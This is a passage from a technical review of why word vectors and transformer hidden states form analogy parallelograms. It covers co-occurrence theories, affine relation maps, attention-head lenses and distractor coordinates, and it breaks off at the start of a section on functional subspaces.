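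Korchinski and colleagues compared this with Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the Google analogy set. Accuracy rose as they added dimensions, at different rates for different relations, and PMI vectors did better than vectors from raw ratios. PMI accuracy levelled off at high dimensions, whereas in the model without noise it reaches 100% once there is a dimension for every attribute. Their accuracy score is stricter than the standard one because it uses straight-line distance to every word in the vocabulary, including the question words.

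The rise with dimension also follows from the model. A factorisation keeps the strongest patterns first, so in the royalty example the first useful coordinate separates royals from commoners but leaves *king* and *queen* in the same place, and the next separates them by gender. Analogies that depend on weaker attributes should therefore appear only at higher dimensions.

### Removing the defining pairs

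In a 2020 experiment, Chiang and colleagues found that analogies survive even if one removes the co-occurrences of the pairs that seem to teach them, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*. Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain this surprising result.

In the model, removing these pairs hardly changes the table. With eight attributes, 128 pairs of words differ only in gender, and they fill 256 of the table's 65,536 cells. Korchinski and colleagues show that the resulting disturbance grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, while the main eigenvalues grow in proportion to the vocabulary size. The offset from *king* to *queen* depends on how both words relate to every other word, so one missing cell makes little difference.

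They tested this on Wikipedia by setting the cells for each relation's defining pairs to zero, and accuracy fell only slightly. This fits poorly with the condition that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed, in which csPMI(king, queen) is central. An exact factorisation would have to move the vectors to reproduce the altered cell, but a compressed one can ignore it. This suggests that compression helps produce the parallelograms rather than only adding error.

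The model tolerates other damage for similar reasons. With 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the possible words, which removes about 98% of the table's cells. They also added random noise to the counts. Accuracy was still excellent once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions, but it eventually fell when they had very many, because the extra dimensions store noise.

This account explains more of the observations than the others do, but it derives the constant ratios by assuming that attributes are independent. Real attributes interact, and Korchinski and colleagues point out that words such as *bank* have several meanings and that some attributes form hierarchies. They also removed words at random, whereas the words missing from a real vocabulary are probably not missing at random.

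### Parallel lines of unequal length

The steps between pairs of words that share a relation can be parallel but differ in length. In *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, Ri, Lee and Verma (2023) illustrate this with two sets of words. *Man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* contain two analogies, one for gender and one for royalty, so both pairs of opposite sides should match. *Run*, *running*, *scream* and *screaming* contain only one, and there is no obvious reason for the step from *run* to *scream* to match the step from *running* to *screaming*.

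Ri and colleagues trained vectors with a contrastive loss, a rule that pulls words that occur together towards each other and pushes other words away. At the optimum, each word's vector points along the weighted average of its neighbours' vectors, minus the average of all vectors. They then proved that if there is a number ζ such that, for every context word x,

p(x | a) − p(x | b) = ζ [p(x | c) − p(x | d)]

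the unit vectors satisfy a − b = ζ(c − d). (In this formula a : b and c : d are the two pairs.) The offsets are parallel, but one is ζ times as long as the other. When ζ is 1 the words form a parallelogram, and otherwise they form a trapezoid. The condition compares differences between probabilities, where the argument from PMI compares ratios.

To see how often this occurs, they put each pair's differences over all context words into one vector and compared these vectors by cosine. True BATS analogies had higher cosines than shuffled pairs or random words. The cosine was 0.99 for prevent : preventing and follow : following, but about 0.0004 for guitar : string and church : altar, where the relation is much vaguer.

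They then tested 984 sets of four words whose cosine was at least 0.9:

| Estimated ζ | Search | Correct word ranked first | Correct word in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 (0.95 to 1.05) | parallelogram | 65.2% of 210 | 87.1% |
| Other values | direction only | 80.0% of 774 | 86.2% |

Across all the analogies, the parallelogram search succeeded 27% of the time. The direction-only search is PairDirection, which did badly on Levy and Goldberg's full test sets. Its success here is good evidence that corpus statistics determine the offsets' direction when the statistics closely satisfy the condition. However, the 984 sets are a small, favourable selection from BATS, which has 98,000 questions.

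Contrastive training had almost the same pairing consistency as skip-gram (0.677 against 0.675) and was also about 50 times faster. The similar consistency shows that pulling and pushing is enough to produce the pattern, but Ri and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary.

The unrestricted search can fail even when the offsets are perfectly parallel, if the example offset is less than half as long as the one it has to match. This follows from the general condition behind the 60-degree rule.

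### Parallelograms without text

Parallelograms can also arise for a reason unrelated to co-occurrence. *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, 2026) considers vectors from which a fixed linear formula computes exactly 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. It examines what such vectors must look like if they use as few dimensions as possible.

His example has four people: a published writer, an unpublished writer, a published non-writer and an unpublished non-writer. One formula must return whether each person writes, another whether they are published, and a third must return 1 for everyone. Three dimensions are enough for this, so the four vectors must satisfy one linear equation. That equation must also hold for the true and false values themselves, or the formulas would give wrong answers. The only possibility, apart from multiples of it, is

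published writer − unpublished writer = published non-writer − unpublished non-writer

which is a parallelogram. In general, with m yes-or-no features and every combination present, the smallest exact arrangement is a cube with m dimensions, possibly stretched or skewed, and all its faces are parallelograms. With more dimensions than necessary, nothing forces the parallelograms to appear.

Here economy produces the same cube as in the attribute model. Quigley says his result does not explain trained embeddings, because they are not exact. He tested GloVe and Word2Vec vectors on features such as those people list for everyday objects, and on categories from the dictionary database WordNet. No feature or category had an exact formula. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than a constant, the median error ranged from 0.51 to 0.89, and the lowest error for any single case was 0.25.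 For most features and categories, a linear boundary could still separate true from false cases, but this weaker property does not imply parallelograms.

### When the test should succeed

In all the text-based accounts, the main requirement is that changing a to a\* alters the surrounding words in the same way as changing b to b\*. This is plausible for inflections, because the past tense makes words such as *yesterday* more likely for almost any verb. It is much less plausible for car : engine and sofa : couch, which belong to the type of BATS relation with the lowest pairing consistency. These accounts also do not cover relations that no offset can express, such as those that link many words to one.

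The words in each pair must also differ in little besides the relation. If *Paris* appears in fashion contexts that *Beijing* lacks, its offset from *France* has an extra part that the offset between *China* and *Beijing* does not. When these extra parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part, and the offsets have equal lengths, the cosine between two offsets is the fraction of their squared length that comes from the shared part. The average cosine of about 0.30 for inflections in the Google News vectors would then mean that the relation supplies about 30% of an offset's squared length. The unrestricted search needs more than 50% under the 60-degree rule.

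Analogies between frequent words should work better, since those words' co-occurrence counts contain less noise. Vectors need enough dimensions to represent the relation, but not so many that the extra ones mostly add noise.

These theories explain why offsets might be equal, which is different from explaining a high score on the standard analogy test. Closeness between word vectors can produce much of that score by itself, so Fournier and Dunbar warn against building a theory to explain it.

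### How far this reaches into transformers

Transformers also learn from text, so they may pick up the same statistics. Korchinski and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why large language models have linear structure. The proofs do not establish this explanation, because they assume a model that gives each word one fixed vector and trains those vectors so that their dot products match co-occurrence.

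In a transformer, the dot product of a hidden state with a row of the unembedding matrix scores a possible next token given the preceding text, which is a different quantity from the PMI of two words. The layers between the input embeddings and the unembedding matrix apply non-linear operations, and none of these theorems shows that an offset between input embeddings would pass through them unchanged. Other researchers have developed theories of directions in transformers, but those theories need their own assumptions and tests.

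Even a proof that text statistics give a transformer's input table parallel offsets would not show that its later layers use them.

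## Which linear structure does the test miss?

In a parallelogram, adding the same offset o to the first word's vector gives the second word's vector in every pair. Algebra rules this out for some relations, whatever text the vectors come from, though those relations can still be linear in a wider sense. Even where a shared offset is possible, a test based on one example pair can miss it.

### Relations that no offset can express

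*Big* and *small* are antonyms of each other. If a single offset o expressed this relation, then big + o = small and small + o = big. Adding these equations gives 2o = 0, so the two words would have the same vector. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) use this proof to argue that the task vectors they extract from transformers are not word offsets. The proof extends to any cycle. Seven steps of "the day after" lead from Monday back to Monday, so a single offset would have to satisfy 7o = 0.

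The proof applies only if the same offset has to work in both directions. A list that always puts the larger thing first (big : small, tall : short) could have a shared offset. If it did, swapping the words in half of the pairs would reverse half of the offsets and reduce the offset concentration to about zero, without changing any word's embedding.

Many-to-one relations fail as exact offsets for a different reason. If Sacramento + o = California and Fresno + o = California, then *Sacramento* and *Fresno* have the same vector. The search can still answer many city-to-state questions correctly, because the right state only has to be the nearest word to the target. Suppose that every city lies within a distance of 1 from the centre of its state's cities, that each state's name lies at this centre plus a fixed step, and that the names are at least 5 apart. The target is then at most 2 from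 the right name (up to 1 for the city in the example pair and 1 for the city in the question) and at least 3 from any other state's name.

### Reflections, projections and rotations

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix W and then adds a constant vector t:

x → Wx + t

A constant offset is the special case in which W leaves x unchanged. Other choices of W can express the relations that an offset cannot.

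For antonyms, W can reverse every coordinate. If m is the midpoint of every antonym pair, the map x → 2m − x takes each word to its opposite. For example, if *hot* is at (3, 1), *cold* at (−1, 1), *big* at (1, 2) and *small* at (1, 0), both pairs have their midpoint at (1, 1), and the map works for all four words. But the offsets from *hot* to *cold* and from *big* to *small* are (−4, 0) and (0, −2), which are at right angles, and the target for hot : cold :: big : ? is (−3, 2), far from *small*.

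It is unrealistic to expect all antonym pairs to share a midpoint, since *hot* and *cold* are about temperature and *big* and *small* are about size. A more plausible map would reverse only the coordinates on which opposites differ and leave the ones that represent the topic unchanged. The pairs would then need to share a midpoint only on the reversed coordinates.

For a many-to-one relation, W can discard what distinguishes the cities in a state. Suppose the first coordinate stands for the state and the second for the individual city, with *Sacramento* at (2, 1), *Fresno* at (2, −1) and *Chicago* at (5, 1). A matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero sends both Californian cities to (2, 0) and *Chicago* to (5, 0). Adding the constant t can then move these points to where the state names are.

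Cycles need a rotation. Place the days of the week at equal distances around a circle, so that each day is 51.4 degrees on from the one before. Rotating by 51.4 degrees takes every day to the next, but the offsets point in all directions:

- The offsets Monday → Tuesday and Thursday → Friday have a cosine of −0.90.
- The seven next-day offsets add up to zero, so their average is zero too.
- Their offset concentration is −0.17, although the arrangement is perfectly regular.
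- For Monday : Tuesday :: Thursday : ?, the nearest day to the target, with the question words barred, is Wednesday.

A single direction also cannot represent a circle. Projecting a circle of weekdays onto a line puts some days in the same place or in the wrong order, and a line that keeps them in order from Monday to Sunday puts those two days at opposite ends. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B contain circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. They also altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and took the effects as evidence that these models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

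Finding a matrix that takes each first word to its partner proves little. With 50 word pairs and 300 numbers per word, some matrix will almost always do this exactly, even if the partners are shuffled. A matrix is evidence of structure only if it also finds the partners of words not used to fit it.

### Affine maps in transformers

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and in two others. Their method takes the map from the model's own computation:

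1. Give the model a prompt that expresses a relation, such as "Miles Davis plays the".
2. Record s, the hidden state of the subject's last token at a middle layer, and o, the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the next token.
3. Calculate the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly.
4. Average the Jacobians of eight examples to get W, and average the remainders o − Ws to get the constant b.
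5. For a new subject, compute βWs + b and check whether it gives the same next token as the full model.

The number β (2.25 for GPT-J) compensates for the fact that the averaged Jacobian tends to underestimate how much o changes. The percentage of matches in step 5, called the map's faithfulness, measures agreement with the model, not with the facts. Hernandez and colleagues tested only subjects for which the model already gave the right answer.

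The map matched the model for a majority of subjects in 48% of the 47 relations they tested. For the relation from a company to its CEO, no linear method they tried matched the model for more than 6% of companies, although GPT-J could name dozens of CEOs correctly. They suggest that the range of possible answers may be too large for the model to encode at a single layer.

Adding a constant offset, the average of o − s, to each new subject's hidden state did worse than the affine map on every type of relation. This is limited evidence against parallelograms, because s and o come from different layers. A constant offset between them assumes that both layers represent words in the same coordinates, which a parallelogram within one layer does not require.

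Unlike a parallelogram score, the method can also test whether the model uses the linear structure. Hernandez and colleagues inverted the maps to find edits to a subject's hidden state, and these edits could make GPT-J continue "Miles Davis plays the" with *guitar* instead of *trumpet*.

### What the maps encode

Later studies complicate the 48% figure. A map for a many-to-one relation can score well by always giving a common answer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) left out the landmark-to-continent relation because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. Faithfulness also counts only the first token of the answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the person-to-university relation, the language model OLMo-3-7B starts its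 answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can get the first token right for those 54 without encoding where any of them studied.

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained a compressed set of maps for 79 relations together. On new subjects, these maps gave the right answer 42% of the time, against 30% for a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. The maps beat the baseline in 49 relations and tied with it in eight.

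They then applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. A map often worked for other relations with the same kind of answer. For example, the maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic overlapped in this way, as did the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a food. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the adjective. Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as "country of", instead of encoding one relation.

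Rohweder and colleagues found that the subject matters more than the relation. In OLMo-3-7B, the maps' faithfulness was 87.5% for capital cities and 7.5% for people's fathers. To predict these differences, they used the prompt "[name] is known for", which mentions none of the relations, and read out a ranking of words from each subject's hidden state. Maps tended to be more faithful when the model's answer ranked higher. The correlation was 0.74 across 28 relations, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. The prediction was poor at the extremes, as maps did better than predicted when there were few possible answers, as with gender, and worse when almost every subject had its own answer, as with parents and CEOs.

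One of their experiments suggests a role for offsets. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and split the capital map and the largest-city map each into a constant and a part that depends on the country. The full capital map gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries. Combining the capital map's constant with the country-dependent part of the largest-city map also gave 12, while the constant alone gave none. The two relations therefore seem to differ mostly by a constant vector, as in the parallelogram picture, except that the model adds it to a transformed version of the country's representation. They tested only two pairs of relations in this way, so the pattern may not be general.

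Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, ran the method on BATS with GPT-J, and separated the matrix from the constant:

| Relations | Matrix alone | Matrix and constant |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms | 90% | 95% |
| Other relations | 40% | 61% |

Adding a constant without a matrix failed on word forms, even though they have the most parallel offsets in static embeddings. These results are compatible because the maps run from a middle layer to the last one, and the matrix also has to carry over the identity of the word. For the relation between a thing and its colour, tested in several languages with Llama-7b, the matrix alone scored 19%, a constant alone 45% and both together 70%. Xia and Kalita left out gradable antonyms such as clean : dirty because of problems in preparing the data, but these would have been an interesting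 test of the reflection idea.

### Why one pair is a noisy guide

Even when an offset can express a relation, the usual test estimates that offset from a single word pair. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) gives the example of *queen*, which is also the name of a band, so the offset from *king* to *queen* reflects some association with rock music as well as the difference in gender.

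Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise. Suppose that each offset has a shared part and a part peculiar to its pair, that all these parts are at right angles, and that two offsets have a cosine of 0.3. The cosine between the average of n offsets and the offset of a new pair is then

0.3 / √(0.3 + 0.7/n)

This is 0.30 for one pair and 0.49 for ten, and it can never exceed 0.55. The better direction should help b\* outrank words other than b. It doesn't help b\* outrank b, because that depends on the dot product between the two offsets, and averaging offsets only averages their dot products with o_b. Averaging should therefore raise the standard score much more than the unrestricted one.

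Drozd and colleagues tested the averaged offset on BATS, holding out two of the 50 pairs at a time and averaging the rest. They also proposed a second method, LRCos, which replaces the offset with a question such as "which word is a capital and is closest to *France*?":

1. Train a logistic regression classifier (a simple model that outputs a probability) to recognise the target class. The known second words, such as *Tokyo* and *Beijing*, are positive examples. The first words and an equal number of random words are negative examples.
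2. For each word x in the vocabulary, multiply the probability that x belongs to the class by cos(x, b).
3. Return the word with the highest product.

Each cell below gives the accuracy with a single pair's offset, then with the averaged offset, then with LRCos:

| Vectors | Inflection | Encyclopedic | Derivation | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 61.0 / 69.8 / 87.2 | 26.5 / 34.6 / 43.6 | 11.2 / 15.2 / 45.6 | 9.1 / 9.6 / 15.4 |
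| GloVe | 59.9 / 68.8 / 74.6 | 31.5 / 44.8 / 40.6 | 10.2 / 11.2 / 17.0 | 10.9 / 13.0 / 16.8 |
| Compressed PMI counts | 44.0 / 51.2 / 65.2 | 18.5 / 30.0 / 39.3 | 9.8 / 13.0 / 30.4 | 10.1 / 12.2 / 18.0 |

Averaging added 7 to 13 points on inflection and encyclopedic relations and at most 4 on the other two types. LRCos helped most on derivation with skip-gram vectors, where it quadrupled accuracy. Drozd and colleagues explain that words ending in *-ness* form a coherent class, whereas the second words in a list of synonyms (*cry*, *automobile*, *faithful*) don't, so the classifier has little to learn from them. LRCos also made different mistakes from the ordinary search, which tends to find the right verb in the wrong form. For ask : asks :: happen : ?, LRCos returned *realizes*, which has the correct ending but is a different verb.

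Neither method uses the pairing, though. The average offset equals the average vector of the second words minus the average vector of the first words, so shuffling the partners would not change it. The classifier is not trained on which country goes with which capital either. In both methods, only the closeness of b and b\* links a country to its own capital. Their success shows that the vectors contain enough information to retrieve the partner, but not that correctly matched pairs have more parallel offsets than mismatched ones. Showing that requires a measure like pairing consistency.

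### What a failed test rules out

A failed test is evidence that the offsets between the unit vectors are not exactly equal. What else it shows depends on the relation. No constant offset can fit antonyms in both directions or days of the week, so failure on these gives no evidence about whether the vectors contain a reflection or a circle. For cities and states, failure may mean only that the cities of a state are too spread out. Failure is most informative for one-to-one relations whose pairs all run in the same direction, where a low standard score makes a large shared offset unlikely.

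A failed test does not show that the vectors lack the relation. The same skip-gram vectors scored 11.2% on derivation with one pair's offset and 45.6% with LRCos. Drozd and colleagues argue that a low score shows only that the method used cannot detect the relation, and they question whether the ordinary search is a sound benchmark for comparing embeddings.

The failure of an affine map also does not rule out linear structure. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on hidden states) to reproduce a model's probabilities for a few allowed answers, such as *past*, *present* and *future*. They report that the probe detected linear structure that the Jacobian method missed, especially for the tense and truthfulness of sentences. Choosing among a few answers is much easier than finding a word in the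 whole vocabulary, so this result does not show that relations like company to CEO are linear.

Sometimes the test fails because of the words it uses. Rohweder and colleagues found that the readout for the actor Rolf Thommessen ranked "whistlebl" highest, apparently because OLMo-3-7B associates the surname with a law firm known for its whistleblowing service. A map that gives the wrong occupation for him may have failed because the model's hidden state represents the law firm instead of the actor.

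## How do transformer activations score, and what lowers the score?

Feucht and colleagues solved 47% of capital-city analogies using hidden states from Llama-2-7b, and 80% after applying a transformation built from the weights of 80 of the model's attention heads. The increase suggests that the hidden states contain fairly regular offsets obscured by other information in the same vectors. Neither figure is comparable with the scores of static embeddings, because testing a transformer involves several choices that testing a table of fixed vectors doesn't.

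### Choices in a transformer test

| Choice | What Feucht and colleagues did | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Compared layers and took the best | Raises it, since the best of many scores is partly luck |
| Token | Used the last token of each word | Raises it, since earlier tokens lack the rest of the word |
| Context | Put the same phrase before every word in a task | Raises it for ambiguous words, lowers it slightly for some others |
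| Candidates | Searched only the words in the task | Raises it a lot |
| Question words | Allowed them as answers | Lowers it a lot |
| Direction | Went from country to capital | Probably lowers it |

The choice of token matters because a transformer can split a word into several tokens. Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, gives the example of *northeastern*, which the model splits into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, so the input table has no vector for the whole word. The model seems to assemble the word's meaning at the last token, which is why Feucht and colleagues take the hidden state there. The assembly takes some layers, so in an early layer the vector for *northeastern* probably represents little more than *astern*.

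The phrase before each word indicates which meaning is intended. Accuracy on currencies was much lower without the phrase "You will have to pay in", perhaps because a word like *real* is hard to recognise as money on its own. Accuracy on common capitals and nationality adjectives was slightly higher with no phrase. Whatever the phrase adds equally to every word cancels out of the offset, so a shared phrase can't create a parallelogram by itself.

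How impressive a score is depends most on the pool of candidate words. The currency task covers 30 countries, so the search chooses among at most 60 words, while Mikolov and colleagues searched 82,000. Suppose each wrong word independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being closer to the target than the right word. The right word would then be nearest more than 99% of the time with 60 candidates, but only about 3 times in 10,000 with 82,000. The real gap is smaller, because wrong words are not independent and the words in the task are the easiest to confuse with the answer. But a small pool does exclude the near-synonyms and plurals that are often closer to the target than the right answer in static embeddings.

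Searching a full vocabulary would also take more work than it did for Word2Vec, because hidden states don't come in a ready-made table. The experimenter would have to run every word through the model, each placed after the chosen phrase.

Feucht and colleagues allowed the question words as answers. They looked for the nearest neighbour "among all possible words in this task", and they report that the wrong answer was often one of the words in the sum. Their scores are therefore unrestricted, but over a small pool of words. Both b and b\* are in that pool, so its size doesn't affect which of them is nearer to the sum, and the 60-degree rule still applies.

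In the Google set's capital-country questions, the answer is the country. Feucht and colleagues used the same pairs, but their formula returns the first word of each pair, so the answer is the capital. Linzen found this direction harder in static embeddings.

### Heads that copy meanings and heads that copy spellings

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that moves information from one token to another. Llama-2-7b has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. In each head, a matrix V compresses a token's hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 128, and a matrix O expands the result back to 4,096 so that the head can add it to another token's hidden state. If a head attended only to a single word with hidden state x, it would add OVx to the other token's hidden state.

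Feucht and colleagues had sorted the heads in an earlier paper, using a copying task that has nothing to do with analogies. Feucht's talk describes the procedure:

1. Run the model on a text that contains *cardinals*, which it splits into *card* and *inals*, and that is about to repeat the word.
2. Run it on a second text that doesn't contain *cardinals*.
3. Copy the output of one head from the first run into the second run.
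4. Check the next token. If *card* has become more likely, the head copies tokens.
5. Check the token after that. If *inals* has become more likely, the head may be copying the whole word.

They repeated this for every head and ranked the results. The heads from step 4 are token induction heads, which copy spellings, and the heads from step 5 are concept induction heads, which copy meanings. A separate test gives some support for the second label. The researchers copied the outputs of the top 80 concept heads for one word into a prompt that asked for the translation of another. The model translated the first word instead almost 40% of the time, which is close to its ordinary accuracy when translating from Japanese to Chinese. For example, a prompt to translate the Spanish for *cloud* into Italian could produce the Italian for *boat*.

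To use the heads on analogies, Feucht and colleagues added up the products of their matrices:

L = Σ O_h V_h, summed over the 80 heads h

They call this matrix the concept lens if it comes from concept heads and the token lens if it comes from token heads. An analogy is correct if the nearest neighbour of La\* − La + Lb is Lb\*. Because L is linear, La\* − La + Lb equals L(b + a\* − a), so the arithmetic stays the same, and the lens only affects which differences between words count as large.

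The heads come from different layers, so their sum is only an approximation. If all 80 were in one layer, Lx would be exactly what they jointly add when they attend only to that word. Feucht and colleagues combined layers because the same shortcut had worked in earlier research. It may have worked because the middle layers of a transformer represent things in similar ways.

### What the lenses changed

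The concept lens did best on tasks about meaning, such as capitals and family words (*son* − *daughter* + *mom* = *dad*), while the token lens did best on many tasks about word forms. For verbs and their present participles, Feucht and colleagues report scores of about 80% with the token lens and about 30% with raw hidden states. Both lenses worked for noun plurals, but only the token lens worked for third-person verbs such as *searches*, perhaps because the ending marks grammatical agreement and adds no meaning.

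This division is good evidence that the lenses do what their names suggest, since a lens that improved the geometry in general would have helped on all the tasks. As a control, Feucht and colleagues also built a lens from all the model's heads. It did worse than the better of the two specialised lenses on every task except adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, which shows that attention weights in general don't explain the gain. But the control differs from the other lenses in the number of heads as well as their type, so 80 heads picked at random would have been a closer match.

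Each head's OV matrix has a rank of at most 128, but the 80 heads in the lens together span all 4,096 dimensions, so the lens isn't strictly a projection onto a subspace of meanings. Feucht and colleagues therefore ranked the directions in the lens by how strongly it stretches them and deleted all but the strongest. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 directions, a sixteenth of the total. Feucht says in the talk that deleting directions didn't improve accuracy either. The deleted directions carry little that the analogies need, and the lens had already shrunk them enough that they did no harm.

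Some tasks failed with every method. Feucht and colleagues expected this for opposites, because no single offset can express them in both directions, and for many-to-one relations, such as a word and its capitalised first letter. They suggest that the information linking a national park to its state may be too complex for the model to encode directly in the vectors. It is more puzzling that the arithmetic worked less well on some relations that look simple, such as present participles. For these relations, the nearest neighbour was often a question word.

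### How spelling lets a question word win

A small addition to the invented space of countries and capitals shows how irrelevant information could cause this. In that space, s is the distance between the two groups and r is the cosine between a country's deviation and its own capital's. Now suppose that each word also has a spelling component of length u, at right angles to everything else. For Greece : Athens :: China : ?, the squared distances from the target are:

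- to *Beijing*: 4 − 4r + 4u²
- to *Athens*: 2 + 2u²
- to any other capital, such as *Rome*: 4 − 2r + 4u²
- to *China*: s² + 2 − 2r + 2u²

The target contains the spelling of three words, *China*, *Athens* and *Greece*, none of which is the spelling of *Beijing*. *Athens* at least shares one of them. With s = 2 and r = 0.9, the squared distances are:

| Spelling (u) | Beijing | Athens | Rome | China |
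|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

*Beijing* ranks above *Rome* however large u is, so the standard score, which excludes question words, would be 100% in every row. If question words are allowed, *Athens* ranks first once u² exceeds 2r − 1. Shrinking the spelling component would restore the right answer without changing the relation, and the concept lens may do this.

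By the same formulas, *Beijing* ranks above *China* only if the groups are far enough apart, and above *Athens* only if r is above 0.5. Grouping alone can put *Beijing* above *China* but not above *Athens*. So 80% accuracy with question words allowed is better evidence of regular, correctly paired offsets than 80% on the standard test would be, even though the pool is small. Direct measurements of the offsets would be better still, but Feucht and colleagues don't report offset concentration or pairing consistency.

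### Word length in Gemma-2-2b

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) identified one such irrelevant property in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They first looked for parallelograms among the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks hidden states down into many directions that often correspond to recognisable concepts, but they got mostly noise. To see why, they used hidden states from an early layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, to compute offsets for the word pairs that Todd and colleagues had collected.

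The direction in which these offsets varied most (their first principal component) mainly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. Li and colleagues give the example Austria : Vienna :: Switzerland : Bern. If each name is a single token, *Vienna* is one letter shorter than *Austria*, but *Bern* is seven letters shorter than *Switzerland*. The two offsets therefore differ a lot along the length direction, however similar they are along the country-to-capital direction. Li and colleagues call such properties distractor features, and they couldn't always tell what a distractor represented.

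Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) was used to remove the distractors. Given offsets labelled by relation, LDA looks for directions along which offsets differ a lot between relations but little within each relation. After projection onto these directions, the offsets formed much tighter clusters, one per relation, and the example looked much more like a trapezoid with parallel sides. The clusters separated more easily in layer 12, a middle layer, than in other layers.

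This shows that word length can hide a regularity, but it is weaker evidence that the regularity involves correct pairs. LDA treats every difference between the offsets within a relation as noise, including, in the invented space, the deviations that link *China* to *Beijing* rather than *Athens*. Removing them would leave only the step from the country group to the capital group, which is the same for right and wrong pairs. Li and colleagues measured how well the clusters separated but didn't report whether *Bern* became the nearest neighbour of the target. A projection that merged all the capitals into one point would separate the clusters very well but make it impossible to retrieve the right capital.

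### A few dimensions can decide the cosine

Cosine similarity sums one product per coordinate, so a coordinate with very large values can dominate the total. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports this in four early transformers. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random words. In Word2Vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed more than about 11%.

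For example, one coordinate in XLNet's last layer averaged 180, while the others had an average close to zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large coordinate were exactly 180 for every word, it would contribute about 32,400 to a vector's squared length, and all the others together would contribute about 455. Two words with nothing else in common would then have a cosine of about 0.99.

A coordinate that is large but constant does surprisingly little damage to the parallelogram test. It cancels out of every offset, and although it pushes all the cosines close to 1, it doesn't spoil their order. A coordinate that varies a lot is much worse. Take the royalty and gender example from the first section and add a third coordinate unrelated to either. If it is 6 for all four words, the target is (3, 1, 6), exactly the position of *queen*. If it is 6 for *woman* and 0 for the other three,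 the target is still (3, 1, 6), but *queen* is now at (3, 1, 0):

| Word | Cosine with target, third coordinate always 6 | Cosine with target, third coordinate 6 only for *woman* |
|---|---|---|
| queen | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| king | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| woman | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| man | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Excluding the question words wouldn't help here, because any unrelated word with a large third coordinate would still score well above *queen*. A word at (0, 0, 6), for example, has a cosine of 0.89 with the target. Offset concentration and pairing consistency would also fall, since a varying coordinate doesn't cancel when one word is subtracted from another.

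Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this second problem by deleting the one or three most dominant coordinates and checking how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The table gives the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain:

| Vectors | One coordinate deleted | Three deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| GPT-2, last layer | 0.819 | 0.232 |
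| RoBERTa, last layer | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| XLNet, last layer | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In XLNet's last layer, which words count as similar depends almost entirely on one coordinate. The input tables of three of the four models did not have this problem, so when a parallelogram score gets worse in later layers, the cause may be the similarity measure more than the representation.

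The coordinates that dominated the cosine generally didn't have a correspondingly large effect on the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting each coordinate to zero in turn and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. The mismatch was milder in BERT's last layer. The values of the dominant coordinates tracked a token's position in the text and whether it was punctuation. Putting a fixed phrase before each word holds the position constant, but only for words with the same number of tokens.

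Standardisation remedies this problem by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity, and the later layers no longer looked worse than the earlier ones. The means and standard deviations should come from ordinary text. If they came from a list of countries and capitals, the coordinates that separate the two groups would have large standard deviations, and dividing by these would shrink the difference between countries and capitals that the test is meant to detect. Other researchers replace the dot product with one derived from the model's output table.

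All four models date from 2018 or 2019, so the numbers don't carry over to current models. But the check takes little compute, and a low parallelogram score from raw hidden states isn't very informative without it.

### Functional subspaces

A different approach is to look for the subspace inside the model's own worked examples. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, gave six models prompts with five example pairs and a final question, for tasks such as antonyms, countries and capitals, and English and French words. The models ranged from GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, to OLMo-2, with 32 billion. The researchers then did the following:

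1. Collect the hidden states of all the tokens in 200 prompts, scale them to unit length and find the 30 directions in which they vary most.
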